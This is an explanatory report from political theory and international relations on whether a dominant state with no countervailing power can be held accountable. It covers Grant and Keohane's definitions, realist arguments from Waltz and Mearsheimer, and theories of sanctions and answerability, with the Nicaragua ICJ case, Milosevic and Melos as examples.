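# Whether accountability can bind a state that faces no countervailing power

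## The question and the concepts it depends on

Political theorists and scholars of international relations have long argued over whether anyone can hold a state to account when nobody has the power to oppose it. A state is dominant, in this report's sense, when it is so much stronger than all the others that no coalition of them can reliably stop it. Such a state may seriously harm people beyond its borders. If no rival, ally, market or court can penalize it, those people may still have a meaningful claim on it, or they may only be able to hope that it behaves well.

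A case from the 1980s shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. The United States backed an armed rebellion against Nicaragua's government and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' tribunal for disputes between states, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Within about a month the Court ordered the United States to stop restricting access to the ports. In November it ruled that it had jurisdiction, partly because the United States had accepted its authority in a 1946 declaration. Two months later the United States announced that it would take no further part. The Court continued without it, and in June 1986 found that the United States had unlawfully used force, intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, infringed its sovereignty and interrupted peaceful maritime commerce. It held that the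 United States owed reparation, in an amount to be settled later. The United States stayed out of the proceedings on the amount and blocked enforcement in the UN Security Council. Nicaragua, by then under a different government, dropped the case in September 1991 and never received any compensation.

The United States was not fully dominant at the time, since the Soviet Union was a nuclear-armed rival, but no one abroad penalized it over this matter. Did the Court nonetheless hold it accountable? The Court had examined the conduct in public and ruled it unlawful, which is more than most victims of powerful states get, but it had not changed anything that the United States was unwilling to change.

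### What it means to hold a state accountable

The political theorist Ruth Grant and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane give the definition of accountability that best suits this question. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), they write that accountability exists where some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met those standards, and impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must also generally recognise the standards as legitimate, and accept that one party has the authority to exercise power and the other has the authority to call it to account. The party with the right to judge is the account-holder. A sanction is any penalty the account-holder imposes after judging, such as loss of office, a prison term, a cut in funding or a trade embargo.

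The Nicaragua case meets part of this definition. The Court judged the conduct of the United States against standards in customary international law and in a 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua. It is less clear whether the United States recognized the Court's authority, because it had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general and then denied that it extended to this dispute. The sanction existed formally but was not carried out. Whether this amounts to weak accountability or none depends on whether sanctions are essential to accountability, which theorists dispute.

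Grant and Keohane also separate accountability from checks and balances, which work beforehand. An American president's veto stops a bill from becoming law unless Congress overrides it, whereas impeachment punishes an official for something already done. Accountability always works after the fact, though the prospect of a penalty can deter abuse in advance. This is a problem when a state is growing stronger, because a later penalty deters only if the state expects that someone will still be able to impose it.

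A good deal of what people call "holding someone accountable" falls outside the definition, and the career of Slobodan Milosevic, the former president of Serbia, shows how much. Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the working paper that preceded their article, sort the events one at a time. On substantial evidence, Milosevic ordered ethnic cleansing on a large scale, which led to thousands of deaths. In 1999 NATO, led by the United States, went to war to force Serbian troops out of the province of Kosovo. Grant and Keohane class the war as punishment through coercion. Outrage at Milosevic's abuses may have motivated it, but NATO used force on its own judgement, outside any procedure that both sides recognised. (An independent commission later called the war legitimate although technically illegal. A justified use of force is still a use of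 force.)

The events that followed combined coercion and accountability. Defeat made Milosevic unpopular, and he fell from power after trying to claim victory by fraud in an election he had lost. This was domestic accountability, with Serbian voters as the account-holders. The United States then put heavy pressure on the new Serbian government to hand him over, which was coercion again. His appearance before a court in The Hague was legal accountability.

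The trial counts as accountability and the war does not, but there might well have been no defendant if a stronger state had not pressured Serbia until it gave him up. No one is in a position to put that kind of pressure on a dominant state. Grant and Keohane's distinction defines accountability but does not show that it can work without power behind it.

They apply the same reasoning to the balance of power, the system in which European states armed or allied against any state that threatened to become overwhelmingly strong. States signed treaties, but if one broke a treaty, the injured state had to enforce its own rights. A king who called off an invasion because three other kings would have marched against him was constrained, but he was not accountable to anyone. Nineteenth-century governments negotiating tariffs likewise limited what each other could get, but they could not hold each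 other accountable because they had no prior obligations to a common institution.

### Restraint and constraint

Accountability is distinct from restraint and constraint. Restraint means that a state does not abuse its power, whatever the reason. Constraint means anything beyond the state's own will that limits what it can do or makes doing it harder or riskier.

A state can show restraint even when nothing constrains it and no one can hold it to account. Suppose a large country could easily take a small neighboring island that has no allies and nothing anyone wants to buy. The large country's leaders leave the island alone because they think conquest is wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the word in a similar but narrower sense, to mean that the United States would decide not to threaten other countries' survival even if it came to possess AI that made this easy.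 The islanders are safe for now, but an election in the large country could bring in leaders willing to take the island. Political theorists call the islanders' position domination, which is subjection to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does.

Constraint can also exist without restraint. NATO's threats and then its bombing put Serbia under heavy constraint by increasing the harm it would suffer if it continued its campaign in Kosovo. Serbia still abused its power, and its forces kept driving people from their homes. At that stage, it answered to no recognised judge.

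The remaining case, accountability on its own, is the hardest of the three to isolate, because a sanction that really hurts is by definition a constraint. The nearest thing to it is accountability with a sanction too small to matter. Grant and Keohane single out the World Trade Organization as the major exception to the rule that powerful states do not let others supervise their conduct. If a tiny country wins a case there against a huge one, every part of the definition of accountability is met: the huge state has accepted the rules and the tribunal's authority, the tribunal has judged against it, and the winner may retaliate with tariffs. But the winner's market may be so small that the loser barely notices the tariffs and keeps the offending measure.

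Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, gives a practical reason to value accountability even if constraint is what limits power. He argues that accountability, once established in institutions, limits abuses regularly and without the enormous costs of coercion. He considers it the better method wherever it is feasible, but concedes that extremely powerful states seem "virtually immune" from it if they refuse to accept it.

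### Accountable to whom

Governments of powerful democracies answer to voters, legislatures and courts at home. Keohane distinguishes internal accountability, to those who delegated the power, from external accountability, to those affected by its use. His example is the World Bank, which answers to the rich governments that fund it, and which many people think should also answer to poor farmers in the countries where it lends. For a state, internal accountability means accountability to its own citizens, and external accountability means accountability to foreigners.

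Internal and external accountability can conflict. Grant and Keohane warn that the mechanisms that make a government responsive to its voters can work against noncitizens, because the voters may want something that harms foreigners. A government could fully satisfy its own public while mining another country's harbours. When people abroad ask whether the United States is accountable, they mostly mean external accountability, which is the kind most in doubt when a state is dominant.

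Apart from power, external accountability also has the problem of who is entitled to demand it. Voters can say that they lent a government its authority and may take it back, but foreigners never lent a state anything and have to base their claim on being affected by what it does. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys gasoline would have a right to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Inside a democracy, a defined public settles who may judge and what counts as abuse, but no such public exists for the world as a whole. Grant and Keohane argue that shared standards have nonetheless begun to form in human rights norms and international law, and that states and their leaders have sometimes had to answer to them. Still, a dominant state that wants to refuse a demand for an account can dispute the judge's standing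 as well as ignore the judge's penalties.

### Where countervailing power comes from

Countervailing power is the capacity of other actors, abroad or at home, to block a state or penalize it for what it does. States face it to different degrees, and Grant and Keohane rank them by how exposed they are. Lenders and donors can supervise a poor country that lives on foreign aid and cut off its money, though such countries often evade their lenders' demands. A middle-power democracy with many ties abroad needs other countries' cooperation too often to ignore them for long. An isolated autocracy that supports itself financially, such as North Korea, is much harder to constrain, even though it is not a great power.

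The only external accountability that very powerful democracies consistently face is criticism from their peers and damage to their reputation. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to hold back the American attack on Iraq by denying it legitimacy. Political scientists use the term soft balancing for this kind of obstruction, which relies on diplomatic, legal or economic means instead of arms. The war went ahead, and Grant and Keohane judge that the United States was "largely immune from sanctions" at the time. But Keohane, writing soon afterwards, took American efforts to mend relations with Europe as a sign that even the United States had to worry about its reputation.

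What an actor can withhold from a state, or inflict on it, in order to change its conduct is that actor's leverage. The main holders are these:

- Rival states, which can arm, form alliances, or obstruct by softer means.
- Allies, which can refuse bases, troops, intelligence or public support.
- Markets, meaning investors who can pull out of a country or charge it more to borrow, and consumers who can stop buying from its firms.
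- Courts, foreign and domestic, which can strike down an act or convict an official, provided that somebody carries out the ruling.
- Citizens, who can vote a government out, protest or strike.
- The soldiers and officials who carry out orders, and who can refuse them, delay them or tell the newspapers.

Soldiers and officials can constrain a government by refusing to carry out its orders, a form of leverage that is easy to overlook. Even a government with a strong army cannot fight a war if that army refuses to fight. Grant and Keohane describe accountability inside an organisation as running in the opposite direction, from superiors who can dismiss or demote to subordinates who must obey.

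A state can be dominant abroad and still face opposition at home. Rivals, allies and foreign investors may have lost all their leverage over it while judges, voters and generals keep theirs. The hard case for accountability is a state over which neither group has leverage, or one whose citizens and soldiers are content with what it does to outsiders.

AI has revived the question because some writers expect it to produce a dominant state. On their view, the first country to build AI far more capable than people could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest describe as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lays out the reasoning that AI that speeds up AI research would widen a small lead until the leading power could neutralise any adversary quickly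 and with little loss to itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this as a move from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. They also report doubts, including the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attack on nuclear forces. Patell and Guest themselves find it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. They observe that states usually hold one another to their promises because they will meet again and can retaliate then. A state with a lasting lead of this kind might have little reason to worry about retaliation.

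Sceptics give two reasons for thinking that a dominant state would be beyond accountability. Realists hold that only opposing power restrains a strong state, so promises and laws do not protect the weak where such power is missing. Others allow that a dominant state might behave well for its own reasons, but hold that this counts as accountability only if some account-holder can impose sanctions. Three replies dispute one or both of these views. Some theorists answer that states follow many rules because their leaders and officials believe in them or take them for granted, without thinking of punishment. Others argue that domestic legislators, judges, voters and officials can still check a government that no foreign power can restrain. A third group argues that a dominant state gains more over time from willing cooperation than from abuse, and so has a self-interested reason to accept limits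 on itself.

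## The realist view that only opposing power restrains a dominant state

Realists explain the conduct of states mainly by power and the fear of it, and they often trace their view to an incident in the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC the Athenians landed about 3,100 heavy infantry on Melos, a small island settled by Spartans that refused to join the Athenian empire. Before attacking, they sent envoys to negotiate. Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue in *The History of the Peloponnesian War*.

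The Athenian envoys refuse at the start to discuss justice. They tell the Melians that right is only in question between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", so the Melians have to argue from Athens' interest. They suggest that the Athenians should preserve the custom of appealing to fairness, because they will need it themselves if their empire ever falls. They add that an attack on a neutral island will make enemies of all the other neutrals. The envoys answer that they accept the risk to their empire, that neutrals on the mainland worry them little, and that their subjects would see a neutral Melos as a sign of weakness. When the Melians put their trust in the gods and in Sparta, the envoys reply that gods and men rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. No Spartan help arrived. The Melians surrendered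 that winter, and the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled the island with 500 colonists.

Sparta was strong enough to defeat Athens and eventually did, so Athens was not dominant. But the Spartans did not come to the Melians' rescue, so the Melians had no more protection than if Sparta had not existed. Thucydides attributes the claim about a law of nature to the Athenian envoys and does not assert it himself. The claim implies that any state with enough power will use it as Athens did. The best-known modern version of realism rests on a weaker claim.

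### The argument from anarchy

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the United States had no rival of its own size. He was answering scholars who thought that democracy, trade and international institutions had made realism obsolete.

He begins from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. A state that is attacked has no police to call, so it has to look after itself, and it cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy. He thinks the spread of democracy does not change this. He grants that democracies rarely fight one another, but calls the internal excellence of states "a brittle basis of peace".

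Waltz argues that international institutions do not supply the missing authority, because powerful states create them and they last in their original form only as long as they serve those states' interests. The United States helped to build the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after the Second World War and abandoned it in 1971, when it no longer suited American interests. Waltz accepts that states obey most international law most of the time, but says that strong states bend or break it when they choose. He cites the mining of Nicaragua's waters as an example.

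NATO is an awkward case for Waltz. He expected the alliance to dwindle and eventually disappear once the Soviet threat was gone, but it took in new members instead. Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin had asked why major states would invest in expanding institutions that did not matter. Waltz answers that NATO survived because the United States wanted to keep its hold on European foreign and military policy. That may be true, but he also blames his failed prediction on having underestimated "America's folly", and his theory is hard to disprove if he can explain its failures that way.

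"In the absence of counterweights," Waltz writes, "a country's internal impulses prevail". During the Cold War, the Soviet threat kept American policy fairly constant. Without it, he expects policy to become capricious, because few vital interests are at stake and leaders can follow domestic politics. By his account, for example, the United States failed to respond to genocidal war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. He finds the same pattern in NATO's expansion, which President Clinton promoted in major speeches in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of East European descent. Bosnians and Russians had a great deal at stake in these decisions but could not vote in the elections that influenced them.

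A dominant state's good intentions do not solve the problem either. Waltz points out that America's founders warned against power without checks and balances, and asks why unbalanced power should be less dangerous between states than inside one. Even if the dominant state acts moderately, weaker states will worry about what it may do later. Its leaders may sincerely believe they are acting for peace and justice, but they define those words to their own liking.

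The founders' analogy fits the danger of unchecked power better than it fits the remedy. The founders could write checks into a constitution and give particular people the job of applying them. Nobody designs the balance of power among states, which arises only if other governments are frightened enough to arm or form alliances. Even when it arises, it only constrains the dominant state and does not make it accountable in Grant and Keohane's sense.

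Waltz predicts that the balance will return. Dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and they give others reason to fear them and build up their own strength, as the enemies of Napoleon and Hitler did. He expected China and Japan to do this first. But he concedes that his theory "cannot say when" the balance will return. He also concedes that a dominant power may suppress balancing, as he thinks the United States did in Europe, and that weak and divided states may be unable to combine against a much stronger one, which he calls the long-standing condition of the Western Hemisphere. Countries in that position may wait a very long time for the protection he expects balancing to provide.

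### The argument for seeking dominance

Waltz thinks sensible states settle for a moderate amount of power because seeking more provokes resistance, a position scholars call defensive realism. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of the rival theory, describes defensive realists as qualified optimists who believe all states could in principle be safe at once if geography or technology favoured the defender.

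In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer (2009) criticizes this optimism as a fellow realist. Waltz does not assume that states act rationally. He thinks that great powers often behave foolishly and that the international system punishes them for it. Mearsheimer questions whether such states can be trusted to form a coalition in time. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany in the 1930s, and in 1941 Hitler came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war. Mearsheimer also takes from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera three examples of states that never faced an effective coalition: Rome, the Ch'in state that unified ancient China, and the nineteenth-century United States in its own hemisphere.

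A prudent state has good reason to become much stronger than all others if its potential enemies may be reckless and its potential allies may not come to its aid. Mearsheimer concludes that such a state should run risks to gain power and seriously consider preventive war against a rising rival. In his earlier book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues more generally that hegemony is the only real insurance in a world without a common authority. He writes in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (The National Interest) that the United States has acted on this logic for most of its history.

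Mearsheimer's account is less reassuring for weaker countries than Waltz's. Waltz thinks a dominant state might harm them out of vanity or because of an election, but he expects other states to check it eventually. In Mearsheimer's account, the dominant state has a sound strategic reason to hold others down, and they may never be able to check it.

The argument has a gap when applied to a state that has already won. It relies on fear as the motive, and a state that no coalition can stop has much less to fear. Fear explains why a state would fight its way to the top and then keep potential rivals weak, but it does not so easily explain why the state would mistreat people who could never threaten it. The explanation can be stretched a long way, since the Athenians saw a threat even in the neutrality of Melos. Norbert Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*,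 also objects to the premises. He argues that the assumptions about uncertain intentions, the primacy of survival and the rationality of leaders are, depending on how one reads them, either untenable or too weak to support the theory. The assumption about intentions is important here because if other governments can learn something dependable about a strong state's intentions, they need not always plan for the worst.

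### When opposition becomes futile

Waltz expects power to provoke opposition, but no countries formed a military alliance against the United States after 1991. Davide Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, tries to explain both with a single graph. It plots a state's security, defined as its probability of survival, against its power, defined as its capabilities relative to those of all other states. As power increases, security rises, then falls, then rises again.

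At first, added power makes a state safer because it deters enemies and makes the state a more valuable ally. Past a certain point, its allies begin to fear its growing control over them more than they fear the common enemy. Some leave the alliance, and neutral states start to worry about what will happen to them if one side wins outright. Once enough of these states have joined the opposing side, each further gain in power makes the state less safe. Fiammenghi cites Germany, which was much stronger in 1905 than in 1887 but less secure, because France, Britain and Russia were all turning against it.

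If the state keeps growing anyway, it may reach a second turning point, which he calls the absolute security threshold. Beyond that point, even a coalition of all its rivals could not defeat it. The other states therefore "bandwagon", siding with the strong state instead of resisting it, and its security rises again.

Fiammenghi puts rough numbers on the two turning points. He takes the first from Jack Levy and William Thompson, who found that Europe's continental powers provoked balancing once they held around a third of the military resources in the system. The second should in theory lie at 50 percent, where one state equals all the others combined, but he lowers it to about 45 percent because alliances never combine their strength perfectly. A coalition holding the other 55 percent would only equal the dominant state if it lost roughly 18 percent of its strength to quarrels and poor coordination.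 He judges that the United States had already passed this second point.

This dispute concerns the last stretch of the curve. On the middle stretch, a state that frightens others loses allies and makes enemies, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. Past the second threshold, that reason largely disappears. Fiammenghi shows this with what he calls subsidies, the benefits that a rising power gives other states so that they will not combine against it, such as American aid for European recovery after 1945. He expects a would-be hegemon to increase these subsidies as its position grows more dangerous, then cut them once it has crossed the threshold and no longer needs anyone's consent.

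Fiammenghi treats the relationship between a strong state and its rivals as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by cheating once but both gain if they cooperate over many rounds. In each round the strong state chooses whether to compensate its rivals, and they choose whether to oppose it. If the game will go on indefinitely, compensation in exchange for acquiescence can be a stable bargain. But the strong state can use its gains from the early rounds to cross the threshold beyond which opposition no longer works, ending the game. Rivals who realise this have a reason to break off the bargain before then.

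The curve is a limited guide to how states treat others, because it tracks how safe the strong state is, and a perfectly safe state may be kind or cruel. Fiammenghi calls the one-third figure relatively arbitrary. He also assumes that weaker states cannot do much to close the gap by arming themselves, which is doubtful when the arms are nuclear. Waltz noted in 2000 that China had only five to seven missiles able to reach almost any American target, and asked whether the United States would risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego. A country with a small share of the world's military power may still be able to do enough damage in return to deter an attack. So a state could hold more than 45 percent of military capabilities and still not be dominant in every respect. It might be free to coerce countries without nuclear weapons but have to treat nuclear-armed countries with great care.

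### How long dominance lasts

A unipolar system has a single great power and no rival able to match it. Waltz called this the least durable arrangement in international politics. A year earlier, William Wohlforth (1999) had argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that it was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was that the United States would fail to stay involved abroad.

Wohlforth based his case partly on the size of the American lead, which spanned the whole range of national power, and partly on geography. The great coalitions of the past had formed against powers in the middle of a landmass, such as France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose neighbours had to worry about armies on their borders. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, so it frightens them less. Wohlforth also thought alliances were a poor substitute for the strength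 of one large state, since their members have to agree before they can act. He did not expect regional integration or differences in economic growth to close the gap soon.

Waltz answered that a new balance of power was emerging slowly by the standards of people living through it, but would come "in the blink of an eye" by those of history. He added that American efforts to preserve the country's lead would end it sooner. He expected China and Japan to help form the new balance, and China has since come much closer to doing so. Scholars still disagree about whether unipolarity is over. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), by Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, disputed the common view that it had ended. A reply from the Cato Institute accepted that the United States was still the most powerful country but called unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

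A balance of power that returns in fifty years is not much help to a country that a dominant state is mistreating now. But the expected wait also affects the dominant state's reasons for restraint. If its leaders think that Waltz is right and rivals will soon catch up, they may want to avoid making enemies who will remember. If they think their lead will last for generations, as Wohlforth's argument suggests it could, they have less reason to worry about making enemies.

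Wohlforth uses "stability" to mean both that the system lasts and that it is peaceful, as *Unrest Assured*, a later article in the same journal, points out. This kind of peace can exist because weaker states know they would lose a war. The Athenians, too, wanted Melos to submit without a fight, and told the Melians that this would be good for both of them.

### What an unopposed state will do

Waltz's premise is that a country's internal impulses prevail when nobody opposes it, and he says that those impulses may be liberal or of some other kind. The conduct of an unopposed state therefore depends on what its impulses are. People often take Waltz to have shown that such a state will abuse its power, but this does not follow from his premise. The absence of rivals would make conquest easier without by itself making anyone want it, so a country whose citizens wanted nothing from their neighbours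 might leave them alone.

Concluding from anarchy that a dominant state will abuse its power requires a further premise. For the Athenian envoys it was their law of nature, and for Mearsheimer it is fear. Waltz argues that states with a surplus of power are tempted to use it, and he finds little evidence of self-restraint in the American record in Central America. Mearsheimer quotes him as saying that "dominant powers have behaved badly". These generalisations from history may well be correct, but they do not follow from anarchy, and the historical record could count against them. As Mearsheimer also stresses, Waltz never claimed that his theory of international politics could explain what particular states do. That would take a separate theory of foreign policy, dealing largely with what happens inside those states.

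This leaves room for the three replies. A leader's belief that some acts are wrong is as much an internal impulse as greed is. Courts and legislatures help decide which impulses become policy, and a government with no rivals may still calculate that moderation serves its interests. Waltz gives an example of such a calculation. After Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz in 1866, Bismarck persuaded his king not to march on Vienna, and Prussia took no Austrian territory. Thirteen years later, Austria was available as an ally. The example doesn't fully support the replies, because Prussia still had other great powers to consider, and Waltz adds that magnanimity in victory is rare.

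Realists answer that a dominant state's self-restraint cannot be relied on. An election or the death of a leader can suddenly change a country's impulses. Benevolent impulses are not necessarily safer for other countries, since democracies have sometimes gone to war to spread democracy. Waltz finds crusades frightening because crusaders define the righteous cause themselves and then try to impose it on others. A weaker government that has to plan its defences twenty years ahead cannot safely assume that the stronger one will still be friendly.

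The strength of the realist case against custom and courts depends on how they compare with balancing, which is not very reliable either. Waltz cannot say when balancing will happen, Mearsheimer lists cases where it never did, and Fiammenghi argues that it stops working just when a state becomes most powerful. A long-standing custom or an independent court might well protect more people than a coalition that takes decades to form.

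Still, realists can fairly argue that an opposing army restrains a state whether or not its leaders want to be restrained. Conscience and self-interest restrain leaders only until they change their minds about what is right or advantageous. To meet this objection, a reply has to identify a restraint that would last even after the leaders wanted to remove it. Domestic institutions look best placed to provide one because they give some people inside the state the power to obstruct others, but this is itself a domestic form of countervailing power.

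## The view that accountability requires someone able to impose sanctions

On one common view, accountability always requires the account-holder to have some power over the party it judges, as a court does when it can stop its own government from acting. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, finds two elements in every satisfactory definition of accountability, information and sanctions. The account-holder must be able to question the powerful party and penalize it for misconduct. Anyone who can penalize another party has at least a little influence over it, so accountability can exist only where the account-holder has some influence over the party it judges.

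Keohane calls this view a truism because it follows from his definition of accountability. His example is Stalin, who was formally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet Union's legislature. Keohane remarks that any member who demanded an account from Stalin would not have been likely to live long. Because the members could not punish Stalin, he did not have to explain his policies to them either.

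The requirement is less demanding than this example suggests. Keohane thinks accountability comes in degrees. A relationship can still count even if the account-holder does not know what to ask, gets incomplete answers and imposes a penalty that changes nothing. But besides having influence, the account-holder must claim a right to it, unlike a blackmailer, and the other party must have real discretion, unlike a recruit drilling on a parade ground. Keohane says that almost every organised group is accountable to some extent by this standard. A state that answered to no one at all would be very unusual.

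Realists make a claim about how states behave, and historical evidence could count against it, whereas Keohane's truism is about what accountability is. Suppose a dominant state treated its neighbours generously for a century and never threatened any of them. This would be evidence against the view that only opposing power restrains states. It would not contradict Keohane, who could say that the state behaved well but that its neighbours could not have held it to account if it had behaved badly.

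### When a sanction deters

A penalty too small to change anything is enough for accountability on Keohane's definition, but people who want protection need one that deters. Economists who study crime, following work by Gary Becker in the 1960s, use a simple condition. A penalty deters if the chance of suffering it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from the offence:

chance of sanction × size of sanction > gain from abuse

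Suppose a government expects to gain 50 from seizing a neighbour's fishing grounds, measuring gains and losses in the same units, and thinks there is an even chance that anyone will punish it. A sanction of 120 carries an expected loss of 0.5 × 120 = 60, which is more than the gain, so the government does not seize them. A sanction of 60 carries an expected loss of only 30, so the government goes ahead, even though the sanction would outweigh the gain if someone imposed it.

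If the government thinks the chance of punishment is only one in a hundred, the sanction has to exceed 5,000 to deter it. Threatening harsher penalties therefore does little to deter a dominant state whose leaders doubt that anyone will impose them. The leaders may also care less about the sanction than the country as a whole does, for example if the seizure wins them an election and the sanction falls on exporters who vote for the other party.

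Someone must also find punishment worthwhile. Keohane observes that sanctions often harm the account-holder too, which limits their use. Suppose the injured country would lose 40 in trade by imposing the sanction of 120, and expects to gain only 30 from better treatment later. Once the fishing grounds are gone, punishing the offender would leave the injured country 10 worse off. If the offender's government can work this out, it will not believe in an even chance of punishment, and the threat of 120 will no longer deter it.

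An offender may go unpunished even when it has many victims. Ten countries might each gain 30 from seeing it punished, 300 in all, but if the country that punishes it loses 40, each might still prefer that another do it. An offender strong enough to retaliate can also raise that loss from 40 to 400. A country that expects to face the same offender many times may accept a loss now to make its later threats believable, but only if it will still be able to hurt the offender.

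### Which mechanisms reach the strongest states

In a 2003 article, Keohane listed eight mechanisms of accountability in democracies, including elections. Grant and Keohane left out elections, because no electorate spans the world, and described seven mechanisms that operate internationally. The table adds the leverage each one needs and whether it reaches a hegemonic state, meaning the leading great power, even if it is not fully dominant.

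| Mechanism | Who judges, and what they can impose | Leverage needed | Does it reach a hegemonic state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in an organisation, who can damage a subordinate's career | Control over jobs, pay and duties | No, because it has no superior |
| Supervisory | States that oversee an international body and can remove its head or limit its powers | Control over the body's mandate and appointments | No, because no other state oversees it |
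| Fiscal | Funders, who can cut a budget | Money the recipient cannot replace | No, because it funds itself |
| Legal | Courts, which can restrict an official's authority or impose criminal penalties | Someone able to carry out the judgment | Barely, because international courts are weak against it |
| Market | Investors, who can refuse capital or charge more for it | Capital the borrower needs | No, according to Grant and Keohane, though this is open to doubt |
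| Peer | Similar organisations or governments, which can withdraw cooperation | Cooperation the state wants | Yes, but weakly |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public, who can damage prestige and self-esteem | A good name that leaders or voters value | Yes, but weakly |

In these two studies, the United States more often holds others to account than gives an account itself. It opposed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali as UN Secretary-General, and he did not get one. Congress withheld American dues to the UN in a long struggle that began in the 1980s. Grant and Keohane also report that senior World Bank officials who severely antagonise the American government have to resign, citing the Bank's former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz. Supervisory and fiscal accountability worked well in these cases because a strong state used them on a weaker body.

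The entry for markets is the least certain. Grant and Keohane write that large and powerful states do not depend on markets, but Keohane later argued that financial markets can limit government borrowing by making debt more expensive. A hegemonic state that borrows heavily could face this pressure. But investors mostly want their money back, and a state can mistreat foreigners badly without becoming a worse credit risk.

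Peer and reputational accountability remain, but both are hard to apply without firm agreement on what counts as legitimate conduct. Even then, criticism may have little effect if the government has ample resources of its own and a public that stays loyal when foreigners condemn its leaders. Grant and Keohane use these advantages to explain why the United States was nearly immune to accountability over Iraq in 2003.

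Critics also need to know what a government has done. The UN Security Council often works in private, and Keohane considers its handling of Rwanda an especially bad example. Before the genocide began, the Council quietly rejected a Belgian request to strengthen the UN mission there, so outsiders did not hear of the decision in time to object.

Foreign criticism can still influence a powerful democracy through its own citizens. Keohane thinks this may be the most effective route to global accountability. The criticism gives domestic opponents of a policy arguments and moral support, and some people who are unmoved by it still worry about their country's reputation. He thinks the American public reacted mildly to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantanamo, and that the stronger reaction elsewhere kept the issue under discussion in the United States. But this route depends on citizens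 being free and willing to object.

The two remaining mechanisms would probably weaken further if a hegemonic state became fully dominant. It would have no peers in the ordinary sense, and it might need little that other governments could withhold. Its reputation would matter to the extent that its leaders or citizens cared what foreigners thought of them. Whether foreigners could then hold it accountable depends on whether their bad opinion counts as a sanction.

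### Whether having to answer is enough

Several theorists think accountability can exist without penalties. Much of their argument builds on a distinction the political scientist Andreas Schedler drew in 1999 between answerability, the duty of officials to inform the public and explain what they do, and enforcement, the capacity to punish officials who break their duties. Schedler's own definition of accountability includes both, but separating them allows theorists to ask whether answerability is worth having by itself.

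Truth commissions are the usual example of accountability without sanctions. In South Africa after apartheid, people who had committed political crimes could receive amnesty if they applied for it and fully disclosed what they had done. Some of them described killings and torture publicly, in front of the victims' families, and were not punished. They still seem to have given an account of their actions. Yet the commission's power came partly from the courts, because people who did not come forward risked prosecution. A dominant state that faced no such threat could refuse to take part.

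Mark Philp, in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), defines accountability without sanctions. An official is accountable if some person or body can require the official to explain and justify their conduct. Philp treats penalties as a separate matter, though they may make officials more willing to comply. This definition works well for a minister who has to face questions in parliament, but the word "require" makes it harder to apply to a dominant state. When the United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice could continue without it but could not make it explain itself. If requiring an answer means being able to get one, Philp's definition also depends on some kind of power.

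The alternative is to read "require" as a matter of right, roughly as the philosopher Stephen Darwall does in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If you are standing on my foot, I can point out that it hurts, and I can also demand that you move. Darwall thinks the demand rests on an authority I have simply as a person, whether or not I can push you off, and that being under a moral obligation means being answerable to others in this way. On this account, a dominant state is accountable to the people it harms whether or not it admits it, and they have a reason to regard its refusal to answer as a further wrong. But Stalin was accountable in this sense too, so it does not distinguish governments that answer for what they do from those that never will.

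Jane Mansbridge argues in *A Contingency Theory of Accountability* (2014) that heavy reliance on sanctions can drive out the motives that make people behave well without them. When the public has good reason to trust officials, it may do better to choose ones who already want the right things and then ask them to explain their decisions, but it needs penalties when it has good reason for distrust. Citizens of a dominant state may be able to follow this advice, but foreigners are worse placed because they have no part in choosing the state's leaders and cannot remove those they were wrong to trust.

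### How much of the dispute is about a word

The two sides may be using "accountability" to mean different things. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call them to account. A dominant state could have the virtue without the mechanism. It might publish its reasons, invite inspectors and answer every question from a foreign parliament, knowing that it could stop whenever it liked.

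The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing disputes like this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. Suppose a dominant state has sent its foreign minister to answer questions before an international commission that cannot impose a penalty. Without the word "accountable", both sides can agree that the minister answered and that the commission judged the answers but could do nothing further, so part of the dispute is verbal.

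Keohane expects demands for answers to have little effect without some way to impose sanctions, and thinks that a power-wielder whom nobody can punish will not have to explain itself at all. A defender of answerability can reply that having to justify a policy in public sometimes makes leaders drop it. Better definitions will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how people behave. The two sides may also disagree about whether a state that gives people an honest explanation but no remedy has given them what it owed.

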